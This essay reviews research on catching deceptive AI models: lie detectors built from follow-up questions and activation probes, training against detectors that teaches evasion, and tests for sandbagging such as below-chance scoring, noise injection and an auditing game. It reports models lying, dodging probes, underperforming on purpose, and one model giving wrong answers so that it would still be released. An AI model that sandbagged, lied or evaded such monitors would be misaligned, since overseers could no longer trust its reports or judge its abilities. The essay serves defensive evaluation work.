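The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that stated probabilities give a bettor no guaranteed profit if and only if they all fit a single picture of what might happen (a probability distribution). That picture doesn't have to be true. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150%, which is consistent but absurdly wrong.

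Lying consistently can be almost as simple as answering honestly. The model that believes the news source is 60% likely to be careful, and the report therefore 74% likely to be true, can make the report look more reliable by claiming that the source is 90% likely to be careful. If it works out everything else as an honest model would, it gives the report an 86% chance of being true and a 14% chance of being false, and passes every logical check. The lie adds only one false number to the work an honest model already does. To tell the same lie, copies that can't see each other's answers only need to start from the same false number, which an instruction or earlier training can supply.

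Fluri and colleagues suggested that consistency checks might catch lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. This assumption is most plausible when a false claim has many consequences that the verifier can check against facts. In the 40-test example, the invented times may agree with each other, but running the tests again would expose them.

Models are also becoming more consistent for reasons unrelated to honesty. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also reduced its contradictions. A lying model trained this way would also contradict itself less.

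### Forty-eight questions after a lie

A lie detector can work without finding a contradiction. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, guessed that a model that had just lied would answer later questions differently, even ones unrelated to the lie. They wrote 48 yes-or-no questions. Half were about lying, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie. Ten were about facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and 14 had no clear answer, including one in an invented language.

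After each suspect statement, they asked 48 follow-up questions one at a time, resetting the conversation after each answer. A simple classifier then turned the answers into a probability that the statement was a lie. They trained the classifier only on answers from GPT-3.5, which they had told either to lie or to be honest about factual questions.

The classifier's AUC was above 0.99 on topics it hadn't seen. The classifier also did well on most of the other models tested, including several that had learned to lie in training. More natural lies were harder to detect. In 52 role-played situations, such as a salesperson hiding a phone's short battery life, the AUC was 0.76. When models agreed with a user's wrong answer, it was 0.42, worse than guessing. Using the odds that the model gave to "yes" and "no", rather than the answers alone, raised the last figure to 0.74.

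GPT-3.5 never admitted to lying when asked directly whether it had just lied. The unrelated questions may have worked because a model that lies once is likely to lie again. The classifier's score closely followed how likely the model was to lie in its next few answers. The classifier wrongly flagged models that were told to lie but hadn't yet lied, and it missed models that had lied but were then told to be truthful.

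A model that lies about one subject but is otherwise honest should therefore be harder to catch. When Pacchiardi and colleagues tested lies about a single topic, the factual questions had an AUC of only 0.71. The questions with no clear answer had an AUC of 0.99, and nobody knows why. These questions may also be hard to prepare for, since a liar can't work out how an honest model would answer them.

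### Which false answers are lies?

A detector's AUC means little unless researchers know which answers were lies. Pacchiardi and colleagues counted an answer as a lie if it was wrong and the model could answer the same question correctly under ordinary instructions. Smith and colleagues argue that such evidence often can't show that a model is trying to deceive.

A model's false answer may be a reflex rather than an attempt to deceive. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. In the same way, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to affect what Alice believes. To find out, researchers would have to change the situation, for example by making the owner sceptical, and see whether the behaviour adapts.

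Role-play can also be mistaken for lying. MASK, a widely used set of situations that tempt models to lie, includes one in which the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the US president whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel. If the model was writing fiction, it wasn't lying to the reader when it made the agent lie.

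Instructions can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. In the MASK situations, by contrast, the model almost always gave its real identity once it was told it could stop role-playing. Researchers who label Gemini's "I am Qwen" as a lie might be training their detector on sincere answers.

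Researchers can avoid having to prove a model's intent by looking for any statement that the model believes to be false. Every strategic lie of the usual kind contains such a statement. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and a model that is keeping up a lie won't report its beliefs truthfully.

### Asking a model whether it lied

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to solve this problem by building models whose beliefs they could check. They modified two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to make 13 versions, each with a secret that it denied when asked. For example, some invent citations in answers about AI safety, and others assume that the user is a woman. The models reason in writing before they answer, and the researchers kept only lies where this reasoning showed clear signs of the secret.

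They also checked whether some of the secrets affected other tasks. They asked one model to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, and it chose the feminine form *allée*, although nothing in the request revealed the user's sex. On tasks like this, versions based on the newer Qwen model acted on the trained belief 78% of the time, and those based on the older one 60%.

Their own detector asks the model whether it lied in its last message, then applies an activation probe, a small classifier that takes in the numbers computed inside the network at the word "yes" or "no". A false denial may differ from an honest one inside the network even when the text is identical. They trained the probe on questions about which country a city is in, and set the cut-off so that it flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

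They compared this with a probe that examines the suspect message itself and with an updated version of the unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The median results were:

| Detector | AUC, lies on instruction | AUC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, lies on instruction | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
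|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probe on the suspect message | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

If the first detector still flagged only 1% of honest answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 would mean that it caught about 31% of the trained lies. For both probes, the AUC fell less than the accuracy, so part of the drop in accuracy came from the cut-off. The probes still tended to score lies above honest answers, but the cut-off had been chosen on ordinary conversations and didn't suit these answers.

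Cooney and colleagues also tested 31 models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on lies they had instructed the models to tell. Every detector was more accurate on models that scored higher on a general index of ability, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The index measures ability rather than size. The result doesn't show whether lies that models are trained to tell also get easier to catch as models improve, because the researchers tested those only on the two similar Qwen models.

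Another language model, which judged the written reasoning along with the answer, did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an unfair advantage because every lie in the set had already left signs in the reasoning. Any attempt to prove that a model lied has this problem, since researchers can include only lies that at least one method can detect, and the best-hidden lies are left out of the test.

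### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, later got much better results on mostly the same secrets. They trained probes on about 163,000 conversations, most of which included a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Some probes also used many layers of the network and many words at once. To test an answer, they filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the model's reply to the follow-up question and compared the probe's two scores.

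In one experiment, a model with a secret goal and a model without one both denied having a secret goal, and nobody could tell from the text which denial was false. The AUC for telling the two apart was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight secrets, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two more. For a model trained to underperform in maths, it was 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Without the example, the model may not have believed that the description applied to it.

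Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and to denying a lie. It takes no training and did about as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908. The method can work even if the model denies lying every time, because the probability of an admission can still be slightly higher after a lie than after a true answer. There may have been similar information behind GPT-3.5's flat denials in 2023, but a verifier can use it only with access to the probabilities as well as the text.

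Two other experiments involved lies that nobody had trained into the models as secrets. In one, the researchers asked a multiple-choice question ten times and kept it only if the model always gave the same answer. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. The probes that took in many words at once usually detected when the model had dropped its own answer, except in the smallest models. In the other experiment, Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions, and the AUC was at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model.

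Hollinsworth and colleagues built one of the eight models. It steers a company's enterprise customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and denies doing so. Their probe caught 94% of these denials while flagging 2% of honest ones. If one answer in a thousand were a lie, about 21 of every 22 flagged answers would be honest.

The same model behaves normally when its instructions describe the user as a free customer. It still denies having the goal in this setting, but the probe caught only 2% of those denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal here. A verifier therefore has to question the model in the situation where it lies, and may not know which situation that is.

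Detection also depends on the kind of lie. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested simpler probes on ten sets of deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B, an older and smaller model. The best single probe had an average AUC of 0.721. Using the best probe for each set raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. Training on many kinds of lies at once, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, may reduce this problem, but the next kind of lie may not resemble any of them.

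### Training a model against the detector

A developer might also use a lie detector's verdicts to train a model to be honest. This could save considerable money. Cundy (2025) said in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that closely checking one long coding session for deception could cost thousands of dollars. But the model might learn to tell lies that the detector misses.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when training with a lie detector makes a model honest and when it teaches the model to evade the detector. They created 65,000 conversations, each with an honest reply and a lie that contradicted information the model had received. They trained an activation probe on 5% of the conversations and used it to screen the rest. Replies that the probe flagged went to a simulated careful reviewer, who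 preferred the truth. Replies that it didn't flag went to a cheaper, less careful reviewer, who preferred the lie. An undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth 1 point, and a detected lie −1.

If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a lie earns 2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t* points on average. Honesty earns more when *t* is above one third, so a detector that catches half of all lies should be good enough, as long as the model keeps telling the same kinds of lies.

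Cundy and Gleave trained models with GRPO, a method in which a model generates several replies to each question and learns from their scores. When the lie detector caught less than about 70 to 75% of the original lies, the trained models lied in over 85% of their replies, and the detector missed almost all of those lies. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied in 8% of its replies.

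Models lied much less after training with DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of replies. With realistic detectors, the lying rate stayed under 25%. DPO never tries out new replies, so training has few chances to find lies that the detector misses.

A penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which had learned from mostly honest replies, also made a large difference. With GRPO and a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the share of lies close to zero, while undetected lies reached about 90% with a weak one. Under the weakest penalty, the model started every reply with the same odd phrase about responding with caution. The strength of the penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

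Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector in training only if it catches more than 90% of lies, along with a strong penalty and a training method that limits experimenting. Their exact thresholds may not carry over to other models, since they come from models with at most 8 billion parameters and from lies that contradict a known fact. Using a more accurate system to score the replies generally led to more lying at the same catch rate, so a developer who improves the scoring system may also need a better detector.

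By that standard, the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested are too weak for lies learned in training. The probe that caught 94% of the Bird Labs denials would meet the standard, but only for enterprise customers, and that model had never trained against the probe.

Cundy and Gleave also advise developers to keep a second monitor out of training, to show whether the model has adapted to the first. In their experiment, the original detector was still somewhat useful because many of the evasive lies scored just under its cut-off but well above honest replies. A lower cut-off would have caught those lies but also produced more false rejects.

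## Can a test tell a model that will not from one that cannot?

A model can also mislead a verifier by getting test questions wrong on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers and governments test whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, and they choose safeguards based on its scores. If the model hides a dangerous ability during the tests, developers may release it with too few safeguards.

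In this section, the honest party is a model that does its best, even if it fails, and the deceiver is a model that deliberately does worse than it could. Failing on purpose takes little effort, whereas an impostor on a video call has to work to support a false claim. The verifier therefore needs a trap task, on which deliberate failure looks different from real inability.

Sandbagging can start with a developer or with the model. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, point out that a developer who wants to avoid regulation could instruct or train a model to look weak. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, underperformed without being told to. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, add that a developer could cause sandbagging by accident,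 by trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only teaching the model not to show it.

### Scoring worse than a guesser

Psychologists test for faked memory loss, deafness or colour blindness by asking a long series of questions with two possible answers each, and telling the person to guess whenever they don't know. Someone who knows none of the answers will get about half of them right. Someone who scores far below half almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, because guessing alone would very rarely produce such a low score.

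With 100 questions, a guesser gets 50 right on average. The chance of getting exactly *k* right is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 100, divided by 2^100. Adding these chances for scores from 0 to 35 gives about 0.2%, or roughly one guesser in 570. A score of 40 or lower is much weaker evidence, because about one guesser in 35 scores that low.

A deceiver can score suspiciously far below chance without knowing every answer. On 100 two-option questions, if it deliberately misses 30 and guesses the other 70, it scores 35 on average. The test is weaker when each question has more options. With ten options, a guesser averages about 10 out of 100, and a score of 2 or lower is about as rare as 35 or lower is with two options. To average 2, a deceiver would have to know 80 of the answers, avoid all of them, and guess on the other 20 questions.

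The verifier also has to put the right answers in random positions. An honest person who can't tell the options apart may always choose the one on the left. If most of the right answers are on the right, that person will look like they are deliberately avoiding the right answers.

### Why the trap catches few people but proves a lot

A faker who understands how a forced choice test works only has to get about half the answers right to avoid detection. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies these tests catch 40 to 60% of people told to fake and clear about 95% of genuine cases. About 40% of fakers choose wrong answers on purpose, and another 45 to 50% mix right and wrong answers to look like they are guessing.

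A warning makes fakers more careful. Orthey and colleagues told students to fake red-green colour blindness and warned them that tests would check for faking. Of the 79 who followed the instructions, 73 mixed right and wrong answers. In the ordinary version of the test, total scores barely separated these students from simulated guessers, with an AUC of 0.53 (0.5 is chance).

A very low score is still strong evidence of faking, because honest people rarely get one. Suppose 10,000 people take the 100-question test, 1% of them are faking, and 40% of the fakers score 35 or lower. Then 40 fakers and about 17 honest people will score that low, so about 70% of the low scorers are faking. (In the earlier example of five challenges, with the same share of deceivers, only 1 in 25 of those who failed was a deceiver.) But the other 60 fakers score above 35, so an ordinary score doesn't show that someone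 is honest.

This result depends on the strict cut-off. If the psychologist instead flags everyone who scores 41 or lower, and this catches half the fakers, the flagged group includes 50 fakers and about 440 honest people.

Mixing right and wrong answers convincingly takes some skill. People who try to answer at random switch between right and wrong about 60% of the time, while a real guesser switches about 50%. In the ordinary version of the colour test, this difference distinguished fakers from real guessers with an AUC of 0.69. In another version, Orthey and colleagues varied how vivid the colours were, which shouldn't affect someone who can't tell the colours apart, but it affected the answers of more than a quarter of the fakers. A model that can use a random number generator would easily avoid both mistakes.

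Other traps use a task that looks hard but is easy even for people with real memory problems, so any poor score is suspicious. In *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, such a test caught 16 of the 20 people told to fake memory problems and flagged nobody else. But *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* points out that such a test works only on people who think the task is hard. It also reports that 48% of US lawyers believe they should tell their clients about psychological tests. A language model may also have learned about these tests from its training data.

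### Small models told to fail

In April 2026, Cacioli, in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), tried the forced-choice trap on three small open models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, under four kinds of instruction, which makes 24,000 answers in all. One instruction told the models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. Another group of instructions included one to pick the answer least likely to be right. The ranges below cover the four subjects:

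| Model | Ordinary instruction | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30–63% | 27–62% | 2–12% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26–58% | 16–42% | 11–34% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26–63% | 22–60% | 3–8% |

A guesser would score 10%. When the models were told to underperform, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below that, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

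Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction, giving the same answer as before to 61 to 89% of the questions in each subject. Llama did get worse, but because it chose option E or F 58% of the time, compared with about 20% under the ordinary instruction, not because it avoided right answers. On physics questions where E was right, Llama scored 33 percentage points higher than it did under the ordinary instruction.

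Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when the instruction was more specific. When told to pick the least likely answer, Qwen scored 2.4% in economics, about 4 of 167 questions. In law, neither model scored clearly below 10%. These two models therefore had the knowledge needed to fall into the trap, but an instruction to underperform didn't make them use it.

Llama's habit might have come from the order of the options in the questions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by collecting another 24,000 answers, half of them with the options rotated so that each one had a new letter. When told to underperform, Llama chose E for 51% of questions in the original order and 50% in the rotated order. After the rotation, it scored 72% when the right answer was at E and 4% when it was at A.

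A verifier who tested Llama only on questions whose right answer was A might therefore conclude that it was avoiding right answers, when it was avoiding the letter A. Llama's individual answers were less stable than the totals. It gave the same letter before and after the rotation on only 37% of questions, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as proof of a fixed habit.

More detailed instructions to sandbag didn't necessarily make models do it more carefully. In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026), two Llama models received six instructions to do badly. The most elaborate told them to work out the most likely answer and then choose another. One model chose option I 99.9% of the time and the other 87%. Their scores were 9.9% and 12.8%, about what random guessing would get. Both models also chose I every time when the prompt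 specified the answer format but contained no question.

A verifier could check whether a model's answers cluster on a few letters. This check would have easily exposed Llama, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals. But Cacioli doesn't know how often an honest model under pressure would show the same pattern, and notes that a more sophisticated model might not show it.

These experiments show that a model can underperform without using what it knows, and such a model wouldn't be expected to score below chance. They can't show how a much more capable model would fail on purpose. It might be better at avoiding right answers, and so more likely to be caught by a score below chance, or it might deliberately keep its score near 10%. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can already adjust their scores to match those of weaker ones.

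The kind of task may also matter. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform but then produced correct code. The paper suggests that tests requiring working code may be more reliable than multiple-choice tests. Training can probably teach models to underperform on such tests too, since one of the models Taylor and colleagues studied sandbagged on hacking challenges that require writing commands and code.

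### Asking the same question in two ways

A verifier can also compare a model's scores on two versions of the same questions, one written like part of an exam and the other like a message from an ordinary user, perhaps with spelling mistakes. A model that does its best should score about the same on both, while a model that fails only when it recognises a test will do worse on the exam version.

An honest model passes this check without doing anything extra. A deceiver must either recognise the casual questions as tests too or do badly for ordinary users, which makes the hidden ability less useful. A developer can avoid this trade-off by password-locking the model, so that it performs poorly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase or another trigger. The model then does equally badly on both versions and passes the check.

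The two versions must be equally hard. Rewriting a question can remove a detail that the model needs, so the verifier should first try both versions on a model it trusts. The verifier also needs many questions. If an honest model gets about 70% of 200 questions right in each version, and its results on the two versions are independent, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 9 percentage points.

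In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, to pursue and conceal a hidden goal, then gave it ordinary data-analysis questions. Half of the time, each question came with a note that the task was part of a test for dangerous abilities, and that the testers would treat a high score as a sign of danger. The note gave the model a reason to sandbag. The model sandbagged on 43% of questions with the note and never without it.

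In many of the other cases, the model's reasoning expressed doubt about the note. Haroen and colleagues therefore trained the model on invented documents that made the note more believable. The share of questions on which the model sandbagged rose to 96% with the note and stayed at zero without it.

This training widens the gap only if a model would sandbag once it believed the note, so an honest model should be unaffected. Haroen and colleagues checked this with an ordinary model in a related honesty test and found no effect. But a model might not believe the documents, so the lack of a gap doesn't prove it is honest.

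The method also has no naturally occurring case to work on yet. Haroen and colleagues searched 13 open-weight models and found none that reliably behaved well because it suspected someone was watching. That is reassuring about those models, but the experiment therefore shows only how well the method exposes a model that is following instructions to deceive.

### Why noise might hurt a deceiver more

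Tice and colleagues tried to disrupt sandbagging by damaging the model slightly. They added random numbers to its parameters and then gave it the test again. They tested about 500 altered copies of each model, using about 100 strengths of noise and five sets of random numbers at each strength.

The idea is that an honest model's usual score depends only on its skill, while a sandbagging model's depends on both its skill and whatever makes it hide that skill. Noise that damages the skill lowers either model's score, but noise that damages only the hiding raises the sandbagging model's score. An honest model's score can't rise this way because it isn't hiding any skill.

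Suppose that noise leaves a model's skill intact 70% of the time and, independently, leaves the hiding of that skill intact 70% of the time. The chance that it spares the skill but breaks the hiding is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. The verifier needs only one altered copy that shows the full ability. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.79^5, or 69%, with five copies, and 99% with twenty.

Tice and colleagues divided the best score among the altered copies by the original score. For models doing their best, this ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 on average, depending on the model and the test. For the same models when sandbagging, it was between 1.18 and 10.3. A simple classifier using only this ratio was right 96% of the time on models it hadn't seen.

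The highest ratio came from Phi-3-medium on school science questions with four options. Since no score can exceed 100%, the original score can't have been much above 10%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The forced-choice test would therefore have detected this model too. Tice and colleagues had explicitly told it to answer incorrectly, which fits Cacioli's finding that a specific instruction can push a model below chance when a vague one doesn't.

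In the most realistic case, researchers told the model Mistral Large to do its best on school mathematics. While looking for the test files, it found a developer's note that a high score would prevent its release. Its accuracy on 30 problems was 67%, while two altered copies of the model solved all 30. The original model wrote in its reasoning that it was giving wrong answers to protect its release.

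Neither of those two copies mentioned the note in its reasoning. The noise may have made the model overlook the reason to sandbag, rather than damaging a separate hiding mechanism. Either way, sandbagging required a step that solving the problem didn't.

But noise doesn't always disrupt hiding an ability more than it disrupts using one. When Taylor and colleagues added noise to two models trained to sandbag, the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The results overlapped too much to distinguish the two kinds of task. In models that had only been instructed to sandbag, the team had typically seen ratios of about 2.

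Training a model to sandbag doesn't by itself explain the weak result, because Tice and colleagues got ratios of 3.1 and 5.0 from two password-locked models. Taylor and colleagues used larger models, different tasks and a different way of training the models to sandbag, and any of these could matter. If hiding a skill and using it depend on the same parts of the network, noise may damage both. Tice and colleagues also warn that noise may reveal less on harder tests, where the skill is more fragile.

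Random noise is imprecise, and using it meant running the test hundreds of times per model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) instead makes targeted changes to attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words.

### An auditing game

In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic published the results of a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to sandbag, and the blue team had to work out which ones. The red team password-locked both sandbagging models so that it could prove the models were able to do better.

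The tests covered common-sense reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, noughts and crosses, and hacking challenges. The blue team could compare each model with a small model it knew was honest. To win, it had to state at least 90% confidence that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and at most 50% confidence that each honest model was.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the numbers inside the models, but it couldn't train them. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It didn't learn its first-phase results before the second phase began.

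| Model | What it was | Confidence in phase one | Confidence in phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in phase one (Oak) and two in phase two (Cedar and Maple). If it had called every model honest, it would have got three right. In its first report, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model it would confidently release.

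The blue team was probably less certain than these figures suggest. Taylor and colleagues think it exaggerated its confidence because the rules gave no credit for a cautious accusation. Oak and Maple both ended at 49%, which counted as a mistake for one and a success for the other.

Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, missed Cedar and made honest models look suspicious. Prompts meant to bring out hidden ability raised some honest models' scores at least as much as they raised Cedar's, and even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised scores.

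Yew shows how hard it is to recognise real inability. The blue team was 95% confident that the model was sandbagging, although it performed as well as it could throughout. Yew was a copy of the small model that the team already knew to be honest, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The team expected a model of its apparent size to do better, and found it suspicious when, for example, Yew repeated commands that had already failed.

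Noughts and crosses caused a similar problem. The small honest model won or drew 97% of its games against a perfect opponent, while some larger honest models did much worse. A verifier who applied the easy-task trap from memory tests, treating any poor score on a simple game as proof of faking, would have accused those larger models too.

The blue team's best evidence in phase one came from a lie detector that used numbers from inside the model. The detector gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but it also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the team didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

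A practice game used simpler models, and its honest models had no misleading habits. The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models, grew moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three honest ones. A verifier's success therefore depends heavily on how much effort someone has put into fooling it.

### One correct example

In phase two, the blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one correct solution from a stronger model, then gave the suspect model the rest of the test. A model that lacks a skill can rarely learn it from one example, but one example may be enough to make a sandbagging model stop hiding a skill it already has.

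This worked on both sandbagging models. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password. The blue team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking challenges, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

Some honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the small trusted model gained 10 on common-sense reasoning. An honest model may know enough to answer but misunderstand the format or use a poor method, and an example can fix that. Such a model scores too low at first without hiding anything.

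An example can also reveal the answer. The opponent in noughts and crosses always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the winning moves in the example. Most models' scores rose to nearly 100% this way, which is weak evidence of how well they play. Oak's 35-point gain was also misleading. Its password raised its score by only 13 points, so much of the gain must have come from something other than the ability it had been trained to hide.

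The verifier also needs an example from the right task, because examples from other tasks don't always help. After training on one science solution, Cedar improved by 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 points at noughts and crosses, although it had seen no example of either. Oak sandbagged on only one task, and training it on examples from other tasks made almost no difference to its performance on that one. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had exposed hidden abilities in some earlier experiments, didn't help with either model.

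### Removing sandbagging without proving it

To detect sandbagging, developers must distinguish between a model that hides its ability and an honest one that happens to improve. Removing sandbagging only requires getting the best performance from every model. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus on removal for now by training each model on examples from the test before measuring what it can do. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack can then use the higher score after training, without knowing why the model scored lower before.

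This is also easier on honest models. If Baobab gains 10 points after training, the developer can update its estimate of what Baobab can do without accusing it of anything. But the developer must check that the gain reflects ability and not a copied answer, or it may restrict a harmless model.

*American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* (Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes an invalid test result from malingering, which means faking or exaggerating on purpose for an outside reward. To conclude that a patient is malingering, a psychologist therefore needs evidence of intent and motive from several sources. A model's improvement after one example likewise shows that its first score was too low, but doesn't show why it was low.

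Developers still need to detect sandbagging even when training can remove it. A developer who raises a model's score without learning that the model was sandbagging won't know to look for the same behaviour on other tasks, where the developer may have no examples to train on. The developer also can't tell whether the training removed all of the sandbagging.

The evidence for removal is promising but narrow. Both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the red team had trained them directly to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging might be harder to remove from a model that does it to protect a goal of its own, because the model could perform well whenever it recognised training and go back to sandbagging afterwards.

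Someone also has to produce the correct example. That is easy for a science question with a known answer, but may be impossible for open-ended research that nobody has done. In that case, the developer could let the model try the task many times and reward its best attempts, as long as the developer can recognise a good one.

A sandbagging model could defeat training by almost never making a good attempt, since training can't reward something that doesn't happen. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 tries, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 tries will include no successes. A model that can't do the task would also fail all 1,000.

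## What decides whether a cost gap lasts as AI improves?

A model that hides a skill by succeeding only once in 10,000 tries has about a 10% chance of revealing it in 1,000 tries. If running the model became 13 times cheaper, the same budget would pay for 13,000 tries, and the chance would rise to 73%. Cheaper AI can therefore help a verifier, but it also helps anyone who uses AI to deceive.

### Falling prices

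The figure of 13 comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a hard science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

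Suppose passing a test costs an honest party $1 and a deceiver $20, and only the deceiver's cost falls, by a factor of 13 each year. After *t* years, the deceiver pays 20/13^*t* dollars. The gap closes when this reaches $1, at *t* = ln 20/ln 13 ≈ 1.17 years, or about 14 months.

The test stops separating the two parties well before then. If a pass is worth $5 to either party, deceiving becomes profitable after six and a half months, when the deceiver still pays five times as much as the honest party.

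Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. A test that only the newest models can pass may therefore lose its cost gap sooner than the average rate of decline suggests.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured a much slower fall. Using the posted prices of 3,208 models and adjusting for their quality, he found that prices roughly halved each year. If each rate stayed constant, the $20 cost would fall as follows:

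| Yearly fall in price | Deceiver's cost reaches $5 | Deceiver's cost reaches $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold (score just reached) | 4 months | 8 months |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye's average) | 6.5 months | 14 months |
| 4.7-fold (two years later) | 11 months | 23 months |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu) | 23 months | 4 years |

Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Text had become cheaper, but reasoning models used more of it per task, and the extra text outweighed the savings. If that continued, the gap would never close.

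A deceiver can choose the cheapest model that passes a test, which is closer to what Roodman and Bye measured. But a deceiver who needs a model to work through a long task pays for all the text it produces, as in Zhu's second measure. Neither average shows how fast the cost of passing a particular test changes, so a verifier has to keep measuring that cost.

Some of the deceiver's costs may not fall as AI improves, and the lasting part of the gap comes from those costs. If $15 of the $20 pays for computing and $5 for a stolen identity, a 13-fold drop in computing costs over a year cuts the total to $6.15, but further drops can't bring it below $5.

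A verifier could try to keep up by making the test harder, but honest people would then need longer to pass it. If their time grew in proportion to the deceiver's computing, 13-fold each year, a ten-second test would take over two minutes after one year and 28 minutes after two.

### A lie that no ability can help

In some tests, the deceiver's chance of passing doesn't depend on its ability. The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if rearranging the dots of one, with its lines attached, can turn it into the other. With 20 dots, there are about 2.4 billion billion arrangements to try.

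Suppose a prover claims that two graphs are not isomorphic, and the verifier can't check this directly. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a way to test the claim in the 1980s:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier shuffles the dots of that graph at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.

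For example, one graph might be a ring of six dots and the other two separate triangles. Both have six dots, each joined to two others. After shuffling, either may look like a tangle, but an honest prover can follow the lines and see whether they form one loop or two.

Suppose a deceiver makes the same claim about two rings of six dots that are merely drawn differently. Shuffling produces any given tangle with the same probability whichever ring the verifier chooses, so the tangle contains no information about the coin and the deceiver can only guess. Its chance of surviving 20 rounds is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. Doubling the number of rounds doubles the honest prover's work and cuts the deceiver's chance to about one in a trillion.

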